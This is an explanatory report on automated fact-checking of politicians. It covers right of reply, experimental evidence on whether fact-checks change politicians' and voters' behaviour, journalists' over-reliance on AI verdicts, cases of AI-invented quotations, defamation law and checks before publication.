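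> We plan to publish an article on Thursday about your record on police funding. In Parliament on 3 March, you called for a larger police budget. On 12 June last year, you voted against a bill that would have increased it. The article will say that your vote appears to conflict with your speech. Links to the recording, the bill and the vote are below. Is anything in this account wrong? Why did you vote against the bill? Please reply by noon on Wednesday so we can include your answer.

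The message gives the exact accusation and the evidence for it. A request for "a comment on police funding" would not be enough, because she would not know she needed to explain her vote. If the article will also suggest a motive, such as pressure from her party, the message has to include that too. The reporter does not need to send the whole article or reveal confidential sources. The reporter also has no reason to quote the software's score, because the politician can only respond to the records behind it.

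The time a reporter gives a politician to reply depends on what she has to look up and how urgent the story is. A few hours may be enough for a remark she made that morning. For a vote from several years ago, two or three working days are more reasonable, because her staff may need to find the bill and her notes, and a contradiction that has existed for years can usually wait. If the reporter sends the question late on Friday and publishes on Saturday, the politician has no real chance to reply. If the deadline has to be short, for example because an election is the next day, the reporter should also telephone.

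The reply may end the story. If the member answers that the same bill would have closed a hospital, and the debate transcript shows that she said so before the vote, there is little left to accuse her of. If the explanation is only partly convincing, the article should put it close to the accusation so that readers see both. The journalist also has to check the reply, since it can contain new factual claims. If a written reply is evasive, the journalist should follow up, as in an interview.

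If the politician does not reply, the article should say exactly what happened and make clear how much time she had, as in "She did not respond to questions sent on Monday morning." "She declined to comment" is accurate only if she or her office said that she would not comment, and "she refused to explain" suggests defiance when she may not have read the email. Before publishing, the reporter should confirm that the message went to the right address. Silence is not an admission, so the article's claim needs as much support as if she had denied it. If she replies after publication, the newsroom can add her answer to the online article with the date, and change the headline if the answer undermines it.

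## Whether scrutiny changes politicians' conduct and voters' judgments

Journalists can question a politician fairly and report her answer without changing her conduct or voters' judgments. Supporters of automated fact-checking usually hope that journalists will find more false or inconsistent statements, that politicians will answer for them or correct them, that politicians will be more accurate or consistent afterwards, and that voters will take the findings into account. Any of these can happen without the others. A reporter may find twice as many false claims and get no corrections, and a minister may correct one figure and misuse another a month later.

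| Outcome | Evidence involving automated tools | Evidence from fact-checking by people |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists find more | Newsrooms' estimates of time saved, and a test with Wikipedia editors | An experiment with messages to journalists |
| Politicians answer or correct | Individual cases with no comparison group | Records of correction requests |
| Politicians become more accurate | An Italian trial in which software helped choose the claims, but which did not test the software | The same trial, and an experiment with US state legislators |
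| Voters change their judgment | The experiments described below did not involve a tool | Survey experiments on corrections and changes of position |

The evidence that software helps is strongest for finding claims and inconsistencies. Wikipedia editors found inconsistencies faster with CLAIRE, and Newtral estimated that it spent much less time detecting claims when it used AI. Neither result shows whether the time saved led to more published fact-checks.

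The effect of scrutiny on politicians and voters depends partly on whether journalists want to check facts. In *Why do journalists fact-check?*, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler (2016) found that local PolitiFact partners had no effect on fact-checking by other newspapers in their states during 2012. In 2014, they sent journalists messages about fact-checking. Messages stressing its high status and journalistic values increased fact-checking coverage, while those about audience demand were somewhat less successful. A tool that saves time may therefore change little in a newsroom that gives fact-checking low priority.

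### Warning American legislators about fact-checkers

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether the threat of a fact-check makes politicians more careful. Before the November 2012 elections, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups of about equal size. The legislators came from nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner, so the threat was real.

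One group received three letters between August and October. The letters reminded legislators that PolitiFact was active in their state and described how a bad rating could harm their reputation and chances of re-election. They included two claims rated "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's worst rating. Another group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. This group was included in case legislators behaved differently merely because someone was watching. The remaining legislators received no letters.

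The researchers then counted the legislators who received a PolitiFact rating of "Half True" or worse before election day. An assistant who did not know who had received which letters also searched a news archive for articles that questioned the legislators' claims. Legislators who received the neutral letters did no better than those who received none, so the researchers combined the two groups.

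| Legislators criticised | Sent warnings | Sent neutral letters or none |
|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the news | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings roughly halved the share of legislators whose accuracy anyone questioned, but this result depends on about six people. Five warned legislators faced criticism, compared with about 11 if they had been criticized at the same rate as the other legislators. If the warnings had no effect, a combined difference this large would occur by chance about 2.8% of the time. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 5.6%, just above the usual 5% limit.

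Warned legislators did not receive less news coverage or put less on their websites, so the letters do not seem to have silenced them. They may have made fewer specific claims, though, which would also leave fact-checkers with less to criticise. The researchers could not tell, because they counted published criticism and did not assess all the legislators' statements. The letters were also personal reminders that fact-checkers do not normally send, so the result does not show what happens when a newsroom starts checking facts or buys software to help.

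A later study, *Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma, 2023), used a similar treatment but found only limited evidence that it made legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial more accurate. This was true even in areas where local media had recently partnered with fact-checkers. Politicians may find it harder to depart from their party's claims during an impeachment than in a local campaign, but the weak result is still a reason not to rely on the 2012 experiment alone.

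### Fact-checking Italian MPs at random

An Italian trial tested fact-checks instead of warnings. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (*Fact-Checking Politicians*, 2026) worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation, for 16 weeks in 2021. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament and collected all their statements from the main Italian news agencies.

In each of ten weeks, a classifier picked out the statements that could be checked, and Pagella Politica's staff identified the incorrect ones. The researchers drew one MP at random from those who had made an incorrect statement that week, then drew one of that MP's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it the following Monday and tagged the MP on Twitter. By the end, it had published fact-checks of ten MPs and none of the other 45.

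The random choice matters because fact-checkers normally choose newsworthy claims. A politician in the middle of a controversy may make fewer false statements a month later simply because the controversy is over. The researchers estimated the effect of a fact-check by comparing changes in the number of incorrect statements per week:

effect = (checked MPs after − checked MPs before) − (other MPs after − other MPs before)

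Subtracting the other MPs' change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the MPs, such as a quiet fortnight in parliament. Before the trial's fact-checks began, the ten MPs made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. A fact-check reduced that number by about 0.38, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks.

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because only MPs who had just made an error could be drawn, and people chosen after a bad week tend to do better in the next one. To see how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the calculation as if Pagella Politica had checked other MPs who were eligible in the same weeks. These MPs' errors also fell, but on average by less than half as much. None of the 1,100 imaginary selections produced a fall as large as the real one. When the researchers allowed for differences between eligible MPs and the rest,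 they found a reduction of about 0.27 incorrect statements a week, which is probably a fairer estimate.

The MPs made about 6.5 fewer statements a week, down from an average of 52, although this estimate is less certain. They did not replace their incorrect statements with correct ones, and a larger share of what they still said was impossible to verify. For example, a politician who had wrongly claimed that unemployment was down by a tenth might now say that families were starting to feel the difference.

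The estimated effect on correct statements was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from about 0.6 fewer a week to 0.5 more. These MPs had made only about 1.1 correct, checkable statements a week to begin with. The trial therefore cannot rule out that fact-checking also discouraged them from making true claims.

Vaguer language would also make claims harder for software to find, because claim-detection models tend to miss boasts that contain no name or number. A newsroom that counted only the false claims its tool flagged might therefore mistake a politician's shift to vaguer language for greater honesty.

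Mattozzi and colleagues think repeated criticism becomes increasingly damaging to a politician. MPs with a negative fact-check in the previous year responded more strongly than the others, which would be surprising if fact-checks merely alerted them to honest mistakes. But only two of the ten checked MPs had such a history, so the comparison is weak evidence. The researchers found no improvement among the checked MPs' party colleagues or fellow committee members, so checking a few politicians may not make others more careful.

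The results were similar when the researchers added a pilot study and an analysis of ordinary fact-checks, for a total of 86 politicians, 20 of whom received a negative fact-check. Across all three samples, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements (3.6%) were checkable, and 448 of those were incorrect. Software is useful for selecting claims because so few statements are both checkable and incorrect. But in the trial, the classifier scanned every MP's statements, whether or not Pagella Politica later checked them. The comparison therefore measures the effect of publishing a fact-check, which should be the same if a person finds the claim by reading.

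Neither the American nor the Italian experiment measured whether politicians became more consistent. A politician who fears being called inconsistent could avoid clear positions, much as the Italian MPs avoided checkable claims.

Elections may not reward honesty either. Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, asked 816 Spanish mayors to flip a coin and report the result. Those who said they got heads would receive a report on the survey's findings. About half should have got heads, so the researchers inferred from the excess that a large share had lied. Mayors who told the truth were less likely to win re-election. This is only a correlation. For instance, mayors from the two major parties lied more, and belonging to a major party may itself help a mayor stay in office.

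### Correction requests and their results

When Full Fact finds an error, it often asks the politician to correct it. Those who do not act after a reasonable time may appear on Full Fact's *MPs who have not corrected the record*, a public list of claims made since January 2022. The list has almost 120 entries, but it leaves out everyone who made a correction, so it cannot show how often requests succeed.

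Full Fact's *Corrections secured, but more needed* (2025) reports that, in one week in May 2025, three MPs corrected claims that more than 24,000 people had been "deported" under Labour. That figure counted all immigration returns, most of which were voluntary. The same week, MailOnline corrected two articles, one by Reform UK leader Nigel Farage, that had confused the number of cases on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of patients.

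Full Fact added two ministers, John Healey and Stephen Kinnock, to the list after they did not correct claims about deportations and the economy. It also said it would start correcting such claims itself, for example by attaching fact-checks to the original posts or alerting broadcasters. Healey appears on the list again for an inaccurate claim about deportations on 10 July, less than two months later, so naming him publicly did not prevent another error on the same subject.

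The entries differ greatly in importance. One is about a minister who cited the wrong paragraph of the Ministerial Code, while others are about a prime minister's claims on the asylum backlog. Full Fact warns readers not to use the list to compare MPs or parties, because Full Fact cannot check everything politicians say.

Many entries concern errors that several politicians made. Nine are for misleading claims about the cost of living in the spring of 2022, and nine more for incorrect numbers of patients on waiting lists. Claim matching is well suited to finding repeated claims, but the list does not record whether software or a person found each one. Without the software, Full Fact would probably still have noticed a prime minister's mistake in a major speech, but it might have missed the same mistake by a backbencher.

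A change in parliamentary rules has made some corrections easier. Ministers already had a formal procedure for correcting Hansard, and in 2023 the House of Commons agreed to extend it to all MPs, as Full Fact had urged. Software can find more errors for MPs to correct, although it did not bring about the rule change.

Full Fact's list shows no obvious improvement since the change, with 31 uncorrected claims from 2022, 31 from 2023, 19 from 2024 and 32 from 2025. These numbers are a poor test of the rule because they depend on how many claims Full Fact pursued, and some of the claims came from interviews or social media, which Hansard does not cover. A more informative test would compare the share of parliamentary errors that MPs corrected before and after the change. Ministers could serve as the comparison group because they already had the procedure.

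The "female health gap" corrections were unusually extensive. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the House of Lords Library and two medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*, also corrected the claim about Britain's ranking. Full Fact's AI tools could help find copies of the claim, but someone first had to investigate the ranking and show what was wrong with it. Because "female health gap" is a distinctive phrase, a person with an ordinary search engine could probably have found many of the same publications, though more slowly.

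Software probably made more difference in 2026, when Plaid Cymru deleted a candidate's post containing an incorrect statistic. Full Fact says its monitoring of candidates' accounts helped it spot claims it might not otherwise have seen. Thousands of candidates were standing, so a journalist would have been unlikely to find that post by chance, although a reader or an opponent might have reported it. Deleting the post stopped more people from seeing it there, but did not correct the number for those who had already read it.

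CalMatters used a database to find how rarely Democrats in California's legislature vote "no". Counting so many votes without one would have been very difficult. It is less clear whether the findings affected legislators. "No" votes already made up less than 1% of Democrats' votes when CalMatters published its analysis in 2024, and they made up about 0.4% in 2025.

The publicity therefore did not visibly change the average. Some individual members may have changed, and nobody knows how the group would have voted without the stories. If a legislator responds to such a story by pledging to stop skipping difficult votes, she has noticed the criticism, and reporters can use the same database to check whether she keeps her pledge.

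### What corrections do to voters' beliefs and opinions

Politicians have more reason to avoid false claims if voters believe the fact-checks and remember them. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) describes eight experiments on this, conducted during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The researchers measured how false claims and fact-checks affected participants' beliefs, then questioned them again a week later and, for six of the claims, after more than two weeks.

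*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9% of a fact-check's effect remained after one week, not 66% as the original article stated. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34.3%, down from the 50% originally reported, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only one of the six corrections followed for that long still had a clear effect. The errata also correct the number of participants to 17,629. A fact-check published a month before an election may therefore need repeating, and journalists can do this when software detects that a politician has repeated the claim.

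The experiments also measured how warmly participants felt towards the people and institutions the claims were about. False claims lowered these ratings by 0.74 points, and fact-checks raised them by 0.80. The effect of fact-checks on factual beliefs was about thirteen times as large. The ratings do not measure whether voters punish the politicians who make false claims.

*The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies of misinformation about abortion. Fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of the political figures who had spread the falsehoods, except those who were already well known. They did not change participants' views on abortion policy.

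This suggests that fact-checks can change opinions most when they cover politicians who are seldom checked, such as those in state and local politics. If a voter knows little about a candidate for the state legislature, one fact-check may be a large part of what she learns. Using automated tools to check more of these candidates could therefore affect opinions more than checking a president again, provided that voters see the results.

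Voters can think less of a candidate without changing their vote. Someone who learns that her preferred candidate exaggerated a crime figure may trust him less but still vote for him because she likes his opponent's policies even less.

### Whether voters punish a change of position

Most experiments on inconsistency have found that politicians lose support when they change position. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, asked 2,694 Americans to rate an imaginary candidate for Congress from 0 to 100. During the campaign, the candidate wanted to raise the annual limit on asylum seekers from 15,000 to 50,000. Only some participants also read what the candidate did after winning.

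| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Campaign position only | 49.0 |
| Kept the position in office | 53.3 |
| Dropped it in office | 42.8 |
| Dropped it, and voters criticised the "flip-flop" | 46.4 |
| Dropped it, and the media criticised it | 46.6 |
| Dropped it, and activists criticised it | 44.9 |

Participants rewarded consistency and punished the change, rating the consistent candidate 10.5 points above the inconsistent one. Gooch had expected criticism to lower the inconsistent candidate's rating further, but after criticism from voters or the media it rose by more than a third of that gap. The smaller rise after criticism from activists could be due to chance. Gooch suggests that participants may have seen the criticism as excessive and sympathised with the candidate.

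The result is a reason to be careful about tone, but it is weak evidence about the effects of careful reporting. Participants read a single sentence saying that the media were criticising the candidate for flip-flopping. They had already learned about the change, so the criticism gave them no new evidence. An article that reveals a reversal readers didn't know about and includes the politician's explanation might have a different effect.

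How voters react when a politician changes position depends largely on whether they prefer the new position. Gooch reports that participants in an experiment by Croco (2016) did not punish imaginary senators for changing their minds about the Iraq war, as long as the senators ended up agreeing with them. In *Flip-Flops and High Heels*, Croco and Gartner (2014) also found that participants reacted to a leader's current policy on a war and did not fault the change itself, whether the leader was a man or a woman. Gooch notes that public opinion had turned against the Iraq war by then, so voters may have been unusually forgiving.

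Research by the political scientists Tomz and Van Houweling helps to explain these reactions, according to Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*. Voters care about how close a politician's position is to their own, but they may also treat consistency as a sign that she can be trusted in future. A simple formula combines the two considerations:

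change in support = (old distance − new distance) − cost of inconsistency

Distance here means the gap between what the voter wants and what the politician proposes. Suppose a politician who opposed any increase in the police budget now supports one of 5%, and she loses 2 points of support with every voter for the inconsistency. For a voter who wants a 6% increase, the distance falls from 6 to 1, so the politician gains 5 points for her new position and ends up 3 ahead. For a voter who wants no increase, the distance grows from 0 to 5, so the politician loses 7 points in total. The numbers are invented, but they show how two voters can read the same accurate article and react in opposite ways. The first voter may well have noticed the inconsistency and decided that the policy matters more.

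Doherty, Dowling and Miller found in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (2016) that the penalty voters impose for inconsistency also varies with the issue and fades over time. Software that searches long archives can retrieve a statement from 20 years ago as easily as one from last month, but voters are likely to care less about the older one. Journalists who want to inform a voter's choice could rank recent reversals higher, especially those that followed soon after a campaign promise.

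Strong party loyalty may protect some politicians from being punished for reversing themselves, although the evidence conflicts. After Trump reversed a decision to withdraw troops from Syria, Croco and two colleagues argued that such reversals no longer changed anyone's opinion of him, according to the University of Maryland. But Evers, Fisher and Schaaf had found in an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for threatening another country and then backing down. His supporters may have objected because they worried that an empty threat would damage the country's credibility.

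### Why an explanation helps

A politician who explains a change of position may avoid much of the damage. Robison tested this in two experiments. In the first, 1,550 Americans read about a candidate's position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. The candidate either kept the same position or switched, and in some versions the candidate who switched gave a reason based on fairness or the bill's likely effects.

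In the second experiment, 1,078 participants read about a member of Congress accused of changing position on a patent bill. Some read that PolitiFact had investigated and cleared the politician, while others read that the accusation was justified. In some versions, the politician then attributed the change to new information or personal conscience.

Changing position without an explanation lowered the politician's ratings, but a satisfactory explanation removed most or all of the loss. An explanation can persuade voters that the politician acted for good reasons, which reduces the penalty for inconsistency. It can also persuade them that the new policy is better, which moves their own position closer to hers. Robison's results suggest that explanations worked mostly by persuading voters about the policy.

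A clarification question can therefore help the politician as well as the voter. If she gives a good reason for the change and her ratings recover, the question was useful because voters can judge it with more information. A newsroom that measured success by how much support politicians lost would count this as a failure. Voters may accept a reason that sounds good but is false, so the journalist still has to check it.

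### A trial that would isolate the effect of a tool

The cases from Britain and California cannot show what journalists would have found without software. Comparing newsrooms that use a tool with those that don't would not isolate the tool's effect either, because newsrooms that adopt one may already be more interested in fact-checking. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, and the experiments by Graves and colleagues and by Mattozzi and colleagues show that journalists and fact-checkers can take part in one.

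The tool could monitor several thousand state legislators or local councillors and store every flag it raises. In each participating newsroom, researchers would randomly divide the politicians into two groups, and journalists would receive alerts about one group but not the other. Reporters could still investigate anyone, so the second group would show what they find without the tool. Journalists could still receive all alerts about claims that threaten immediate harm.

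Alerts might shift reporters' attention towards the politicians in the alert group and away from the rest, without increasing the total number of fact-checks. Comparing the two groups would then exaggerate the tool's benefit. To detect this, the trial should also randomly assign some newsrooms to receive no alerts, and compare total fact-checks in newsrooms with and without them. The newsrooms without alerts could receive the tool a year later.

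Another group of newsrooms could receive money equal to the software's cost to spend on extra reporting hours. An editor deciding whether to buy a licence needs to know whether the tool works better than a part-time reporter, not just whether it works better than nothing.

The researchers would have to measure each outcome separately. They could count the confirmed errors and contradictions journalists found per hour of work, including time spent on false flags, and record politicians' replies, corrections, deletions and explanations. They should compare the groups as assigned, including journalists who ignored their alerts, because the tool's effect in practice depends on whether journalists use it.

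To measure later accuracy, people who do not know which group a politician is in should assess a random sample of statements from both groups. Researchers who relied on published fact-checks would find more errors in the alert group simply because journalists were watching those politicians more closely. The sample must include statements that the tool did not flag, so that researchers can tell whether politicians have become vaguer. To measure consistency, researchers could compare politicians' new statements with their earlier statements and votes, and distinguish changes that politicians openly explained from changes they denied.

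The trial would also have to be large. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of politicians needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of politicians with the outcome in the two groups. To detect a fall from 2.8% to 1.3%, the difference in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment, a trial would need about 1,400 politicians in each group. Their experiment had about 390 in the warned group and 780 in the other. Assessing each politician's statements directly would reduce the number needed, because errors are more common than published criticism of them.

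To measure voters' judgments, researchers would need a separate survey in the politicians' constituencies. They should ask people what they had read as well as whom they supported, since a story that few local voters see can hardly change the result. They could repeat the questions after a few weeks, when the effect of a fact-check may have faded.

A smaller trial could test correction requests. When claim matching shows that many politicians have repeated the same false claim, a fact-checking organisation could send requests to a randomly chosen group of them and contact the rest two weeks later. The difference between the two groups' correction rates during those two weeks would show how much the requests added to the effect of the published fact-check.

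## Preventing and correcting false accusations

A mistaken fact-check can change a politician's conduct and her voters' opinions just as a correct one can. Newsrooms therefore need to catch wrong flags before publication and correct any they publish.

### How a wrong flag becomes an accusation

Suppose software flags a member of parliament for contradicting herself because she called for a bigger police budget in March, nine months after voting against an increase. The software's explanation is fluent and gives both dates, but it leaves out that the bill she voted against would also have closed a hospital. A reporter with an hour until deadline confirms the date of the vote and writes the story without reading the bill. An editor, who hasn't read the bill either, approves the story after comparing it with the reporter's notes, which are a copy of the software's explanation.

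More editing doesn't help if everyone works from the same summary. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes how his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 faulty quotations, including some that AI had invented.

Other outlets may then copy the mistake. In May 2026, at least eight British and American titles fell for a picture of Thai policemen who had supposedly dressed in drag to catch a drug dealer, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of errors kept by the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). The picture came from a police station's Facebook page, but someone had used AI to add the costumes. Tobitt also quotes Les Perreaux, a Canadian editor who accepted an article from an apparently fictitious writer because other publications had already printed his work. Perreaux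 called this a "trust cascade" in which "publication itself becomes a credential". Sources that repeat one another can mislead automated checkers in the same way.

### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Most experiments on it have tested members of the public, but journalists do it too. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), student and professional journalists made short news videos with an AI tool. The researchers attributed 11 of the 15 major problems in the videos to the tool, and the journalists had not fixed those 11. The most common was a tone too cheerful for the subject.

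*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to checking a tool's flag. In it, 208 people, none recruited as journalists, saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that participants could open on the same screen. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

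Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the system was uncertain. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used wrong verdicts. But only 55% to 57% of participants with an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. Journalists who leave documents unopened may miss evidence that a verdict is wrong.

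Confidence scores can mislead too. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers chose claims so that half the verdicts at each level were wrong. Scores in real use may be more informative, but a newsroom has to check this against its own flags before relying on the scores. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described detectors of AI-generated media that gave results such as "99.9%" without a useful explanation.

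Explanations seem to help most when they are easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people weighed the effort against the benefit when deciding whether to examine an explanation. Its five experiments involved 731 people, and most used mazes. When a tool flags a politician's statement, a link to the exact moment in a recording is therefore likely to be more useful than three paragraphs of reasoning.

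Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. According to a review of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do. But three versions failed in a test in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating, so reporters on a deadline may try to bypass them.

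None of these experiments required journalists to open the original source before approving a flag, so nobody knows how many published errors such a rule would prevent. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that journalists would find the rule easier to follow if the source appeared beside the flag. In their experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

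Familiarity with a subject may not protect a reporter either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more, or considered themselves more familiar with the topic, were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Relying on a chatbot may also weaken a reporter's own skills. Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification* describes a month-long study in which 67 people were 21% more accurate at detecting false information with a chatbot's help, but got worse at detecting it unaided. Journalists could guard against this by regularly checking some claims without the tool.

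### Wrong verdicts mislead readers

Readers are unlikely to catch the errors that journalists miss. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after discussing them with a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on average when the chatbot correctly confirmed it, and fell by about as much when the chatbot wrongly called it false.

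Labelling false headlines as true had a smaller effect than labelling true headlines as false, raising trust by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. This difference matters for politicians because labelling a true statement false produces a false accusation. The chatbots correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines, even though they were instructed to consult professional fact-checks where possible.

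An earlier experiment found the same problem with a much weaker model. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 2,159 participants fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Belief in the true headlines that it called false fell by almost 13 percentage points. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, while ChatGPT's did not widen it. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the results from GPT-5.1 suggest that readers still believe the remaining ones.

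### Invented quotations in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2026, The New York Times published a quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, appeared to call members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and tell them to resign that night. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as his words. The newspaper wrote in an editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. On 1 May, more than two weeks after publication, it replaced the quotation with one from a speech in April. Tobitt mentions no sanction against the reporter.

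The real quotation differed in substance as well as tone. Poilievre had said that voters should be able to petition to remove members who switch parties, not that those members should resign at once. If the invented version had stayed in a searchable archive, software could have compared it with the April speech and flagged a false contradiction.

In February 2026, the American technology site Ars Technica published invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. The reporter, Benj Edwards, was working while ill and had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool. When the tool would not process the post, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase in his notes, which he used without checking it against the blog. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article within days, called the incident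 a serious failure of standards and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site dismissed Edwards and now forbids using AI to extract or summarise material that an article attributes to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

Tobitt lists several similar failures in Europe:

| Case | Failed check | Correction and consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Politiken, Denmark, May 2025: false details about an author's books and prizes | Staff used an open AI tool instead of the newspaper's own, and nobody verified the result | Politiken corrected the article and reviewed its AI guidelines |
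| Peter Vandermeersch, former head of Mediahuis Ireland, March 2026: invented quotations on his blog | He trusted AI summaries of reports, and left two errors uncorrected after noticing them in 2025 | The newspaper NRC found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts, and Mediahuis suspended him |
| Berlingske, Denmark, May 2026: invented experts and quotations | A tool meant to summarise quotations from an earlier article never received that article | Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist |

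Several of these organisations already had rules that should have prevented the error. In most cases, someone had asked a tool for a summary or extract of an existing text and then treated the output as the original text. Searching the original for the quoted words would have exposed the invented quotations in seconds. Nobody has measured how common such errors are, but a misquoted researcher writing in Columbia Journalism Review calls fake quotations a growing menace.

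### Who answers for a defamatory claim

A newsroom that publishes a false and damaging statement is generally responsible for it, whether a reporter or a language model wrote the first draft. Blaming the software company is unlikely to help. Knowing Machines, a research project, notes that OpenAI's terms of use make users "responsible" for ChatGPT's output.

Politicians find it much harder to win a defamation case in the United States than in the United Kingdom. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling in New York Times v. Sullivan, American public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The court later extended this rule to other public figures. A reporter who carelessly but honestly trusted a tool may therefore not be liable, but one who published despite serious doubts could be. The court ruled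 in 1991 that if a quotation was altered, the change must also materially affect its meaning.

Under the Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales, politicians face the same test as other claimants. A politician must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation, but she does not have to prove that the statement is false. The publisher must prove that it is substantially true or use another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest. A newspaper that had neither opened the source nor offered a right of reply would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws, with similar public-interest defences.

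Courts have only begun to decide when AI companies are liable for false accusations their tools generate. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because a reasonable user in those circumstances would not have taken the output as fact. Tedone (2026) argues that this reasoning may become harder to sustain as people rely on AI for everyday decisions. The reasoning would also do little to protect a newspaper that printed the output as fact.

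In July 2026, a Delaware court allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue his lawsuit against Google over false statements by its AI, including accusations of sexual assault, according to OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). The court has not decided whether Google is liable. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that he dropped that case.

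In the other decision, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that the court treated such a summary as a new statement by Google because it does more than link to other sites. Security Management adds that the court denied the summaries free-speech protection and that Google plans to appeal. If other courts follow this reasoning, a newsroom that shows readers automated verdicts could not defend them as search results.

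Many defamation claims never reach a judgment. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) discusses the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Hood did not pursue the case.

### Checks before publication

Storing a copy of the source protects against invented quotations and later edits. When a tool flags a statement, the newsroom saves the full page, transcript or recording with the date and web address. Before publication, someone searches the saved text for every quotation and reads the surrounding passages. For spoken statements, the copy has to include the audio because the transcript may contain errors.

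A second reader who has not seen the tool's verdict reads both full passages and decides whether they conflict. This protects the newsroom against a persuasive but mistaken explanation from the tool. If she receives only flagged pairs, she will soon expect a contradiction each time, so the newsroom should mix in pairs the tool did not flag.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and judging headlines. In the first, people received advice from an AI. In the second, a person and an AI judged each case independently, and another person decided if they disagreed. The second method was correct 4.45 percentage points more often overall. But when the AI was wrong, the second method did almost 12 points worse, because the AI's answer stood if either person agreed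 with it.

That is a bad rule for accusations. A newsroom could instead require both readers to confirm a flag without giving the AI a vote. Suppose each reader accepts 80% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Wrong flags accepted | Correct flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 20% | 80% |
| The AI and either reader agree | 36% | 96% |
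| Both readers agree | 4% | 64% |

Requiring two readers to agree removes most wrong flags but also rejects more than a third of the correct ones. The newsroom can investigate disputed flags further instead of deleting them. In practice, the readers will make some of the same mistakes. For example, both may miss the same clause in a bill. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Two readers therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation by less than the table suggests.

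### A monthly audit

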